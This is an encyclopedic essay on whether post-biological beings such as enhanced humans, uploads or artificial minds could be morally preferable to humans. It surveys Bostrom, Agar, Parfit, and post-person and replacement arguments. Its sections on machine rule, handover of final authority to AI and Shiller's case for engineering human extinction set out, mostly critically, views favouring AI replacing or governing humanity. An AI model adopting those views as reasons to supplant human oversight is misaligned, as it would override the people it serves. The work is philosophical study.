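# Could post-biological beings be morally preferable to humans, and what is human diversity worth?

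## What is being compared, and what would count as better

A post-biological agent is a being that thinks and acts without depending on an evolved biological body, such as an artificial mind or a person who had moved from a brain into a computer. Since at least the 1920s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that such beings, or humans thoroughly remade by technology, could be morally preferable to the humans alive now. This could mean that they would live better lives, matter more morally, behave better or govern better. Other people think humanity is worth keeping even if something better could replace it. Many of them particularly value human diversity, the variety of bodies, temperaments, cultures and ways of life that a population of designed minds might lack.

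People in this debate often talk past each other, because they compare different beings, picture different futures and mean different things by "better".

### The candidates

Present humans are the baseline. Enhanced humans still have a biological body but have altered it with drugs, genetic changes or devices. The alteration can be slight, and the examples in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (Ross, 2020) start with coffee and replacement joints. It can also affect the next generation. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited human germ cells in the hope of protecting the resulting twins from HIV. A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond any present human's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as Ross reports it, requires only one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without technology. Under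 this definition, someone who lived for a thousand years would be posthuman even if their memory and temper were ordinary.

An uploaded mind would be a working copy of a particular person's brain, running on a computer. An artificial mind would have no human original, so it could not claim to be somebody who already existed, as an upload might. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds would differ more from one another than a human mind differs from a cat's. A single verdict on all artificial minds is therefore unlikely to be right.

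### Early history

The British physicist J. D. Bernal described several of these beings in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), where he wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end." He imagined people spending 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body before surgeons moved the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and whatever sense organs it needed. Brains wired together would form compound minds that outlived their members.

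The biologist Julian Huxley made the word "transhumanism" famous. In *Transhumanism* (1957), he defined it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he had education and the inner life in mind more than surgery. He had already used the word in a 1951 lecture, according to *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), and may have picked it up from the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall. Today the word means the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and that they would do well to use it that way.

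The roboticist Hans Moravec dropped the condition that man remain man. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a "postbiological" world with humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which did not much alarm him. Ten years later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and advised humans to bow out, after a comfortable retirement, once they had nothing left to contribute.

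### Three futures

One chapter of Bernal's book contains three outcomes that later writers often treat as one. The first is self-transformation, which Bernal expected of a minority of scientists and technicians, perhaps ten per cent of the world, who would then draw away from everyone else. The second is replacement, in which humanity dies out, by choice or not, and artificial beings take its place. Bernal considered a less extreme version, in which the Earth might not have room for both kinds and the altered humans would cut the numbers of the rest until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. The third is machine rule, in which humans survive but machines govern them. In Bernal's version the altered humans are in charge, and the old humanity keeps the Earth as "a human zoo", so well managed that nobody inside would know. The voluntary form of machine rule is handover, in which humans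 give AI the final say over how society is run, and Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, thinks this could be close.

Someone can prefer one of these futures and dread another. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer did not want this, but thought it much better than everybody dying. The line between self-change and replacement is harder to draw. Successionism is the view that replacement of humanity by AI would be good or right. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides a larger group of people who reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of people like themselves.

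Public remarks are often too vague to show which position the speaker holds. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to endorse the replacement of humans. His sentence doesn't rule out humans living on, however.

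Self-change could also become replacement without anyone intending it. Ross asks how a person benefits from becoming posthuman if the posthuman is no longer that person. If uploading destroys the brain and the upload is only a copy, then a world where everyone uploaded would be one where everyone had died and been replaced by copies, even if they had expected to survive.

### Four senses of "morally preferable"

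Calling a kind of being morally preferable to humans may mean that its members' lives go better for them. This is a claim about welfare, and philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. It may instead mean that these beings have higher moral status, so that their interests count for more for their own sake. It may mean that they behave better, for example by lying, stealing and killing less. Or it may mean that a society made up of such beings, or run by them, produces better results, such as less poverty or fewer wars.

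Shulman and Bostrom coin two terms to separate welfare from moral status. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, while a "super-patient" has superhuman moral status. If a human and a machine have equally intense headaches and the machine's matters more, the reason is that the machine is a super-patient, not that it suffers more. Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible. Some hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. Shelly Kagan thinks that the capacities that give humans their status come in degrees and could go higher.

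A being can also be a super-beneficiary just by needing less energy, without living any better than a human. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds going for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, though each of those months might be no more pleasant than a human's.

A machine that never lies and feels nothing behaves better than any human adult as far as honesty goes. If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, its life goes neither well nor badly. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, its life may go well or badly, since Shulman and Bostrom argue that a digital mind, conscious or not, could have preferences in the sense that we need them to explain its behaviour. If moral status requires consciousness, the machine has none, though some philosophers deny that consciousness is required.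 The results of its honesty depend on who employs it, since it could serve a court as a witness or a secret police as an informer. A blissful creature that cheats its neighbours has nearly the opposite profile, with high welfare and bad conduct.

These senses of "better" overlap in one respect, because many theories of welfare count moral virtue among the goods that make a life go well. On those theories, a being that behaves better also lives somewhat better. But such a theory needs its own argument, because good behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

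### An objection to the yardstick

All four comparisons use "the human" as the baseline. Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, questions whether the human is a fixed category and whether it should be a moral standard. Transhumanists and critical posthumanists both use the term "the posthuman", but they mean different things by it. For transhumanists, the posthuman is a future being with more of what people already prize, such as longer life, sharper intellect and better moods. Critical posthumanists use the word for a way of thinking about people now, as creatures bound up with animals, machines and their surroundings rather than as self-contained rational individuals.

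The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), attacked Moravec's assumption that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body and remain the same mind. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti argued in *The Posthuman* (2013) that the "Man" of European humanism was never a neutral measure, because it took one sort of European male as the model and ranked other people, and animals, below him. Ross cites the sociologist Steve Fuller's contrast between a movement that places humanity back in the natural environment and one that aims to enhance the bodies we are born with or do without them.

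Critical posthumanism creates problems for both sides of the debate about replacement. If there is no human essence, defenders of humanity cannot appeal to one. But Braidotti's readers would see a ranking by intelligence or efficiency, with machines at the top, as a repeat of the old hierarchy that put humans there.

### Kinds of value and kinds of reason

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about. It can have both. Huxley, for example, called understanding and enjoyment ends in themselves as well as tools for a job. If human variety has only instrumental value, because it leads to inventions, then a machine that invented more would do just as well. But losing variety would be a loss if it also has final value, however many inventions the machine supplied.

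*A Distinction in Value* (1999) distinguishes final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from intrinsic value, which depends on its internal properties. Philosophers traditionally assumed that whatever is valuable for its own sake is valuable because of its internal properties, but Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, and several others reject this assumption. For example, a wedding ring can matter to its owner for its own sake because of its history, while an atom-for-atom duplicate would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that some people find intrinsic value in certain animal species. Humanity might have intrinsic value too, or it might be valuable for its own sake because of its history, as the ring is. If its value is like the ring's, a list of internal properties on which machines score higher would leave out what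 makes humanity valuable.

Reasons can also be impartial or based on attachment. Impartial reasons apply to anyone, whatever their position, while reasons of attachment apply to a person because of some relation, as a parent has reason to favour their own child. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that a species may favour its own members, much as states treat their citizens more generously than poorer foreigners. They warn that people once used similar arguments to defend oppressing other human groups. They add that attachment need not follow species, since someone's AI assistant could be closer to them than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

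Impartial reasons and attachments can favor different outcomes without anyone making a mistake. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, describes a girl who has a child at fourteen and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with a better start, which Parfit thinks would have been the better outcome. But if she loves the child she has, it is not irrational for her to have no regret, all things considered.

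### The non-identity problem

The girl's decision was not worse for her child, whose life is worth living and who would otherwise never have existed. This makes it hard to say what the objection to her decision is, a difficulty Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month earlier or later, someone else would have been born. The problem therefore also arises for large policies, which change whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit supposed that after one or two centuries, nobody living in a community would have existed if it had chosen a different policy.

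His clearest case has numbers. Each year 2,000 children are born with a certain disability, which is not so severe as to make life doubtfully worth living. Half of the cases come from Condition J, which doctors can detect and treat during pregnancy. The other half come from Condition K, which has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it need only postpone conceiving. There is money for one testing programme:

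| Programme funded | Disabled children born each year | What would have happened to them under the other programme |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy testing (J) | 1,000 | They would never have existed; their parents would have had other children |
| Preconception testing (K) | 1,000 | Doctors would have cured them before birth |

Many people assume that what is bad must be bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition. On that view, the government should fund pregnancy testing rather than preconception testing, because cancelling pregnancy testing would be worse for 1,000 children a year, while cancelling preconception testing would be worse for no one. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, because the same number of children would be left disabled either way, and one group would be no worse off than the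 other. He called this the No-Difference View, and he knew more people who accepted it than rejected it. Some philosophers, including David Boonin, keep the person-affecting intuition and conclude that many choices of this kind are not wrong.

Decisions about posthumans have the same structure. Suppose that humanity dwindles over several generations while artificial minds multiply. The new minds are no better off than they would otherwise have been, because they would not otherwise have existed, and the humans who are never conceived are no worse off. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict person-affecting ethic implies no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if this would harm existing people. That protection presumably does not extend to humans who lose out in a later generation, if the choice itself changed who was born into it. Replacing humanity by killing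 living people is different, because it is plainly bad for them.

Anyone who compares outcomes impersonally, ignoring who is in them, has to decide how to compare populations of different sizes. Parfit's first principle was that if two outcomes have the same number of people, the one whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. But software is easy to copy, so a human future and a digital one would rarely contain equal numbers. Adding up welfare gives an answer for any numbers. Ten billion lives at 100 units each total one trillion units, while two trillion lives at one unit each, barely worth living, total two trillion and so count as better. Parfit found this sort of result repugnant and looked for a "Theory X" that would avoid it while still condemning the girl's choice, but philosophers have not agreed on one.

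### What evidence can settle

Conduct is the easiest of the four senses to study. Researchers can put people and machines in the same situation and count how often each lies, though the count covers only the situations they tested. Claims about a society's results need historical evidence, above all the record of governments that tried to monitor or improve their populations. Formal models can also help by showing what follows from a set of assumptions, but researchers must separately check whether those assumptions fit any real society.

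Welfare is harder to compare. Researchers must choose a theory of welfare before they can measure anything. They can ask humans how their lives are going and compare the answers with behaviour and health. But a machine's statement that it is happy may reflect only its training text, and researchers cannot ask beings that do not exist yet.

Experiments can settle little about moral status. Researchers might establish that a being has a richer memory or a better grasp of its own future than any human, but it would take argument to decide whether its pain therefore counts for more. Surveys can show what people want, which helps us understand their attachments and which arrangements they would accept or resist, but this is poor evidence of how well a posthuman's life would go.

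## The argument that enhanced humans would live better or count for more

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good for the people living them, and that most humans alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman. Both claims are about welfare, and Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status. He sets aside whether anyone can make posthumans, what it would cost and how it would affect society. Other philosophers have since made a separate claim, more alarming for people who remain unenhanced, that a sufficiently enhanced person would matter more than an ordinary one.

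### Bostrom's three capacities

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond the present human maximum. The general capacities are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (including memory, reasoning and the ability to appreciate music or a joke) and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people).

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine going through the change. At first your bad knee heals, you concentrate better and your friends find you more fun. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak", and play games that no ordinary human could follow. The early improvements stay within the human range, and few people would turn them down. He has to show that life would keep getting better beyond that range.

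Bostrom's best evidence concerns healthspan. People buy cars with air bags, visit doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work, so they evidently value staying alive and well highly. Their stated preferences are less clear. In one poll, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without cigarettes, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people give the culturally approved answer when asked simply whether they want to live that long, and he trusts their behaviour more.

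He also thinks that a 90-year-old is a better judge than a 20-year-old of whether a 91st year is worth having. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any time alive for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. These answers support the case for longer life more than the case for better health.

For cognition, Bostrom relies on his impression that gifted people want further improvement at least as much as everyone else does. A millionaire gets little from another $100, but a good musician seems to gain a lot from becoming a better one. Bostrom guesses that this would hold even in solitary confinement, with instruments and books but no audience to impress. If every gain is rewarding up to the top of the human range, it would be odd for the rewards to stop there. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal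 and that some gifted people may have become gifted because they wanted it more. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns improvement from good to excellent, and becoming posthuman would be a far larger change.

Emotion is the hardest case, because people disagree about what a better emotional character would be. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might have valuable feelings that we understand as poorly as a small child understands romantic love. More generally, he thinks the range of lives open to posthumans is enormously larger than the human range, so it would be surprising if all the best lives were human ones. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley who learn that there are plains, forests and a sea beyond the mountains. They could reasonably expect to find something valuable there, but also deserts. Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and claims only that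 some would be very good and that people could aim for those.

### Surviving the change

Bostrom also considers the worry that someone who became posthuman would no longer be the same person. He supposes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. If surgeons gradually turned Bloggs into Haydn, Bloggs would lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and might cease to exist.

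Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman without losing all this. He thinks survival is most plausible if the change is gradual, the person freely and competently chooses each step, and the new abilities leave the old ones intact and sometimes in use. It also helps if the person keeps their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and if the change fits their own story of their life. He does not think every condition has to hold. He points out that adults have far greater capacities than infants and cannot remember being infants, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. He uses the same comparison against Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect its early and late parts.

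Growing up is an imperfect comparison, because an infant has no marriage or vocation to lose. Bostrom partly allows for this by granting that becoming posthuman may be bad for Bloggs, all things considered, if his deepest commitment is to his wife and she strongly opposes it. But he doubts that many people have commitments that rule it out.

A related objection is that what is good for a creature depends on its own way of life. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, so a human may not benefit from becoming a posthuman. Bostrom answers that a clover literally has no interests, whereas a person can want to be different. Needing sleep gives humans a reason to sleep, but no reason to remain creatures that need it.

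### Can anyone know that posthumanity would be better?

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that transhumanists have given no good reason to believe that posthumanity would be beneficial. Posthumanity would result from countless separate choices by people with different values, and since nobody can calculate what that result would be, Vaccari concludes that it cannot serve as a reason for anything. Some of the choices would not reflect what people wanted. In an example Vaccari takes from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, fifty out of a hundred identical people enhance themselves and so win a larger share of the available jobs, money or partners. The other fifty must then do the same or lose out.

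Vaccari also denies that greater capacities reliably lead to better lives. He borrows the character of Cynthia, whose great empathy could have made her a kind social worker but who instead sells nonexistent properties to vulnerable pensioners. A child whose parents gave it mathematical genius might prefer beer and soap operas. Bostrom holds that capacities, like health and money, *normally* add to a life, though not always. Vaccari finds "normally" hard to define here. Bostrom admits some indeterminacy because there is no posthuman society to examine, and he stipulates one that suits its inhabitants about as well as ours suits us.

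Vaccari then examines four accounts of value that he finds in Bostrom's writings:

| Account of value | How it would support becoming posthuman | Vaccari's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Compare the lives a person could have and choose the best | It may help with a single choice but cannot be projected over generations |
| Intrinsic | Memory, intelligence and health are good for their own sake | It does not follow that more of them is better, and the benefit depends on circumstances |
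| Shared | Most people already want these things | This is an appeal to popularity, and transhumanist values belong to a narrow culture |
| Absolute | Posthuman values may already be ours, though we cannot yet appreciate them | People would have to accept an unknown as a reason |

The last account draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is valuable to a person if they would value it under ideal conditions, including full acquaintance with it. On this view, Bach's Mass in B Minor may be among the musical values of someone who has never heard it. But posthumans with a keener sense of smell might come to savour dog excrement, an example Vaccari takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, and that gives parents today no reason to raise a child who would enjoy it.

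Vaccari's objection is strong against posthumanity as a goal for the whole species. It is weaker against Bostrom's 2008 claim that most people have at least one possible posthuman life that could be good for them. An example is the life of someone who stayed in perfect health until 150 but was otherwise unchanged, and we can understand why that might be good without predicting the future of civilisation. However, Bostrom's claim is so modest that it hardly helps anyone decide which enhancements to develop. Vaccari adds that his argument counts against people who want to stop enhancement because they expect an appalling posthuman future.

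The philosopher David Roden went further in *Posthuman Life* (2014), claiming that nobody can evaluate posthumans before they exist. According to Vaccari, Roden worries that posthuman experience might be incommensurable with ours, so that no common scale could rank the two. If Roden is right, both enthusiasm and dread are premature, and the only way to find out whether making posthumans was a mistake would be to make some. The thesis is much more plausible for minds very unlike ours than for a healthy 150-year-old human.

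### What radical enhancement would cost

Agar accepts that enhancement could have large benefits but thinks that too much of it would destroy things we rightly value. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he defends moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or just beyond what is now possible for humans, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond that. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years and thinking a thousand times faster.

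He had already defended species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. The blog post *species relativist argument* (2011) supplies his unstated premises, starting with the claim that humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their own values. If posthumans would no longer care about what we care about, we have reason not to become them, even if they would be quite satisfied with the result.

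Chess illustrates what Agar thinks people would lose through radical enhancement. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that capacity on a brain implant could compete with it, but would miss the experience Kasparov had of slowly developing a talent. Agar calls this experience an internal good, one that belongs to the activity itself. Faster cures for cancer would be an external good, and he does not deny that radically enhanced scientists might supply them. He also argues that we are right to be uninterested in the activities of radically enhanced people. *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that this is because we cannot accurately imagine what it is like to engage in them.

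*Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017), which Agar co-wrote, extends the worry to relationships. It calls a change "transformative" if it significantly alters the value someone places on their experiences or achievements. A radically enhanced person might remember a marriage but no longer see the point of it. Bostrom might answer that the enhanced person understands more and so judges better. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar denies that we must accept an enhanced person's view of our love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen.

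The reviewer of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found much of this speculative. Chess would leave room for ingenuity unless each implant held every possible game, and people brilliant enough to find our problems boring could presumably find harder ones. Agar doubts that a human memory could sustain an identity over two centuries, but enhancement might strengthen memory as well. The reviewer also points out that American segregationists saw racial integration as a threat to their fundamental values, so a change can overturn someone's values without being bad. This is a fair point, but Agar's case still gives a person who loves their present life a reason to decline radical enhancement. It is much harder to show that a different person, with different attachments, should decline it too.

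Agar makes a separate moral argument about how researchers would develop life extension. Healthy and comfortable young people would be unlikely to risk their lives in early trials, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to do it. The reviewer agrees that this would be wrong if there were no other way to run the trials.

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes a way to avoid the sudden loss of values. Each generation would enhance itself only moderately and come to treat its new abilities as normal. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though no one would have changed radically within their own lifetime. Children would have to receive some of the accumulated enhancements before birth or in their early years, so that they never had an unenhanced adult self to lose. Brennan concedes that most transhumanists would find this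 disappointing, because they would die long before the process finished. The proposal protects each individual from a break in their own life, but the final generation could still find our music, friendships and games worthless.

### Personhood as a threshold

A very long-lived and intelligent person might have a better life than ours without having a stronger claim to it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any enhancement could give a person such a claim. On the broadly Kantian account he discusses, persons are beings with a capacity for practical rationality, who can hold others accountable and answer for their own conduct. Some people reason far better than others, but everyone who reasons well enough has the same moral status. Raising the capacity further would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

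Two other considerations support Buchanan's view. Persons are already inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for some greater benefit, and it is hard to see what could improve on that. Also, nobody has described what the next threshold would be. Buchanan accepts that a failure to imagine one doesn't prove that there isn't one, but he "remains doubtful", according to DeGrazia's *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012).

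### Agar's argument for post-persons

Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons like us, are possible. He distinguishes moral enhancement in the usual sense, which makes people better motivated or better behaved, from enhancement of moral status, which would entitle them to better treatment from others whether or not they behaved any better.

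Agar agrees that personhood is a threshold but thinks there could be another one above it. A school that teaches Spanish might put students of quite different ability in its intermediate class, where small differences would not matter, but still move a student who improved enough up to the advanced class. Similarly, all human persons may share one moral status, with a higher one above it. Agar also follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in treating inviolability as a matter of degree. If it is permissible to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to save a town, then persons are not absolutely inviolable, and it could take an even greater emergency to justify sacrificing a post-person.

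Agar thinks it is unsurprising that we cannot describe the higher threshold. If it consists in a way of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could reason that way, at least haltingly, just as anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. So we would have to be post-persons to know what makes them special.

So far this shows only that post-persons are possible. To show that they are likely, Agar gives an inductive argument:

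1. Rocks have a moral status of zero.
2. Sentient animals such as sheep have a higher status than rocks.
3. Persons have a higher status than sheep.
4. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so there is a vast range of possible minds above ours.
5. Since there are three statuses in the small range we know, there is probably at least one more in the vast range above it.

Beings with much better minds than ours would be able to tell whether they count for more than we do, and Agar thinks we should defer to them if they sincerely said so. He already defers to better mathematicians when they tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

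Agar calls the argument moderately strong and compares it favourably with the reasoning behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which starts from a single inhabited planet. But three cases are still very few, and one of them is a rock, which has no moral status. Each known step up in status also came with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then acting on reasons. A being that reasons much better than we do would have more of a capacity we already have, so the pattern does not clearly predict another step up.

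Michael Hauskeller questioned the idea that moral status comes in ascending levels. He takes talk of moral status to be mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no moral status because it cannot feel or think, so nothing we do to it can hurt it. If that is all moral status amounts to, we cannot infer a higher level from the existence of lower ones. Someone would have to name a capacity that posthumans have and explain why it matters.

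### Other routes to a higher status

Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, thinks post-persons are easier to conceive of than Agar supposes. If moral status depends on a being's interests, as many utilitarians believe, then beings that were telepathic or lived for hundreds of centuries would have interests that we lack, and these could mark a new threshold of status. Sparrow thinks Buchanan's account doesn't secure our status either, because the standard for practical reasoning might rise. Adults deny that young children are full persons even though children can reason to some extent. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might likewise think we cannot hold a thought long enough to reason properly. We would then no longer count as persons, in addition to having superiors.

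Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) describes three ways a being could have higher moral standing than humans. One is to have far more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. Shulman and Bostrom's super-patients could arise this way. But we don't apply this standard to each other, since nobody thinks that moody people, who feel more joy and more suffering, deserve more consideration than calm people. Schwitzgebel sees two ways around this objection. Superhumans might have so much more that they differ from us in kind, or they might deserve more weight in practice while remaining our formal equals, as a utilitarian can save a human before a mouse without thinking that the mouse's pain counts for less.

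Enhanced humans might also count for more because they have a capacity we cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Anyone who thinks that moral standing has several sources will find this hard to rule out, because there is no obvious reason to believe that humans have all of them. But nobody could use this argument to show that a particular being ranks above us, since we couldn't recognise the capacity.

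Schwitzgebel's remaining argument concerns an artificial person that might split into a hundred copies and later merge back into one. If each person counts equally, it is unclear whether this being counts once, a hundred times or something in between, and there may be no right answer. For some purposes we might decide to give it more weight than a human, without holding that any single subject matters more than a human. Buchanan's threshold doesn't rule this out, because his principle makes persons equal but doesn't determine how many persons are present.

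### Supreme opportunities

Agar concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong because ordinary people would then deserve less than they do now. He does not assume that post-persons would be cruel. In his scenario, they respect everyone's moral status and treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve.

At present, it may be permissible to sacrifice a person to prevent a great many deaths, in what McMahan calls a supreme emergency. It is not permissible to do so just to gain a large benefit, so researchers may not perform lethal experiments on people even to cure a terrible disease, though they do perform them on monkeys. Agar calls the chance to gain such a benefit a "supreme opportunity" and argues that post-persons could justifiably sacrifice us for one. Our close biological relation to them might make us ideal subjects for their medical research, and we should not expect much in return.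 Rhesus monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would treat a monkey with the resulting drugs while human patients were still waiting.

The argument depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice persons for benefits. One explanation is that persons are capable of practical reason, in which case we would keep our protection after post-persons arrived, because we would still have that capacity. Another is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case we would lose our protection once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation, citing as evidence that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the sake of humans. But carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, so these examples fit the first explanation equally well. This is a serious gap, because if the first explanation is correct, post-persons could have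 a higher status than us and still have no right to experiment on us.

Sparrow accepts Agar's conclusion but thinks he has understated the danger. He argues that we should care most about whether post-persons would sacrifice us, with or without a right to do so. Humans abuse animals on an enormous scale, including primates with as good a claim to personhood as many humans have, and post-persons might treat us similarly. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is more hopeful, suggesting that the philosopher Peter Singer may be right that we have badly misjudged the moral importance of animals. Post-persons with superior moral insight might agree with him and therefore treat us better than we treat monkeys. Both predictions extrapolate from human conduct to beings who are supposed to be very unlike humans, the kind of inference Roden warns against.

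Other replies in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, including Persson's *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), accept that post-persons may be possible but dispute whether creating them would be so bad. Douglas's *The harms of status enhancement could be compensated or outweighed* (2013) argues that the gains could make up for the losses. Agar answers that we have no obligation to create post-persons and can avoid the burden of their needs by never creating them. This resembles the person-affecting view that Parfit's cases challenge. Someone who compares outcomes impersonally would also count the good lives that post-persons could have, and might give those lives extra weight because of post-persons' higher status.

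### A duty to create them

Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, argues for the opposite duty, to create beings with a higher moral status than ours. He thinks Agar wrongly assumes that only a cognitive capacity could raise moral status. Most people know roughly what is right but often fail to do it. Rakić imagines himself taking the last seat on a bus in front of a heavily pregnant woman because he is tired. He claims that a being who always acted on its moral beliefs would differ from us in kind and so have a higher status. Post-persons of this sort are easy to imagine. He insists that humans must choose the enhancement freely, because coercion would diminish their standing as moral agents.

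Rakić expects morally enhanced post-persons to spare us. Humans already hesitate to wipe out chimpanzees or dogs, and he thinks post-persons should hesitate more, especially as they would owe us their existence. He accepts that this is only probable, and that they might still sacrifice us to deal with some emergencies or take some opportunities. He then offers what he regards as a proof that we should create them anyway. Because post-persons are morally enhanced, they make better moral judgments than we do. If they decided to annihilate us, their decision would therefore be morally superior to our wish to survive. Rakić concludes that, because we ought to improve our moral judgments, we have a duty to create post-persons, although he allows that we might do so gradually or delay it.

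The syllogism is valid, but it proves much less than Rakić needs. A better judge can still be wrong in a particular case, so such a judge's decision to annihilate humanity would not necessarily be right. A duty to improve one's own judgment is also different from a duty to create someone else with better judgment. And Rakić defines moral enhancement as a stronger inclination to act on one's moral beliefs, which does not make those beliefs true. A fanatic who never wavered would meet that definition. Even a wise and consistent being might not have a higher status, since we do not think that honest people have stronger rights than people who often lie.

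Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, makes the more practical argument that self-interest alone would give us a reason to create moral post-persons. He expects them to be at least as good as the best humans, whom we admire for putting other people's interests first. One of his examples is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov. If post-persons were like Socha, they would promote our interests even at the expense of their own. But Socha was helping other persons, while post-persons would be dealing with beings of lower moral status. A closer comparison is how morally admirable people treat animals, and many such people eat meat and approve of medical experiments on monkeys.

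## The argument for replacing humanity with artificial beings

Rakić thinks we have a duty to create post-persons even though they might annihilate us. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that once people can design artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. Shiller doesn't claim that our successors would have a higher moral status, only that their lives would go better, so his argument could succeed even if post-persons are impossible.

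### What people could build

Shiller starts with two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate the beauty of a theorem. The most controversial part is the claim that they could be conscious, which Shiller defends only briefly, in a footnote. Shiller argues that neurons seem to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so they could probably build something that acts as we do. We would then have the same kind of evidence for its consciousness as we have for that of animals, which behave somewhat as we do because of similar processes in their heads. But a machine that learned to talk from human writing might sound like us for quite different reasons,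 which would make the comparison with animals much weaker.

The argument also assumes that human vices will be fairly easy to leave out. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive, whether or not it made them happy. As a result we age, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat outsiders badly. Shiller sees no reason why an intelligent being must have these faults. He imagines successors who are wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

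### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller's main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make life much better for later generations whenever the sacrifice would be comparatively small, even if our choice changes who those later beings are. He defends it by appealing to the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which he expects most readers to accept already. Under that principle, we must not improve our own well-being by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice changes who they are. For example, we can't excuse heavy pollution by pointing out that the people who suffer from global warming would never have existed without the pollution.

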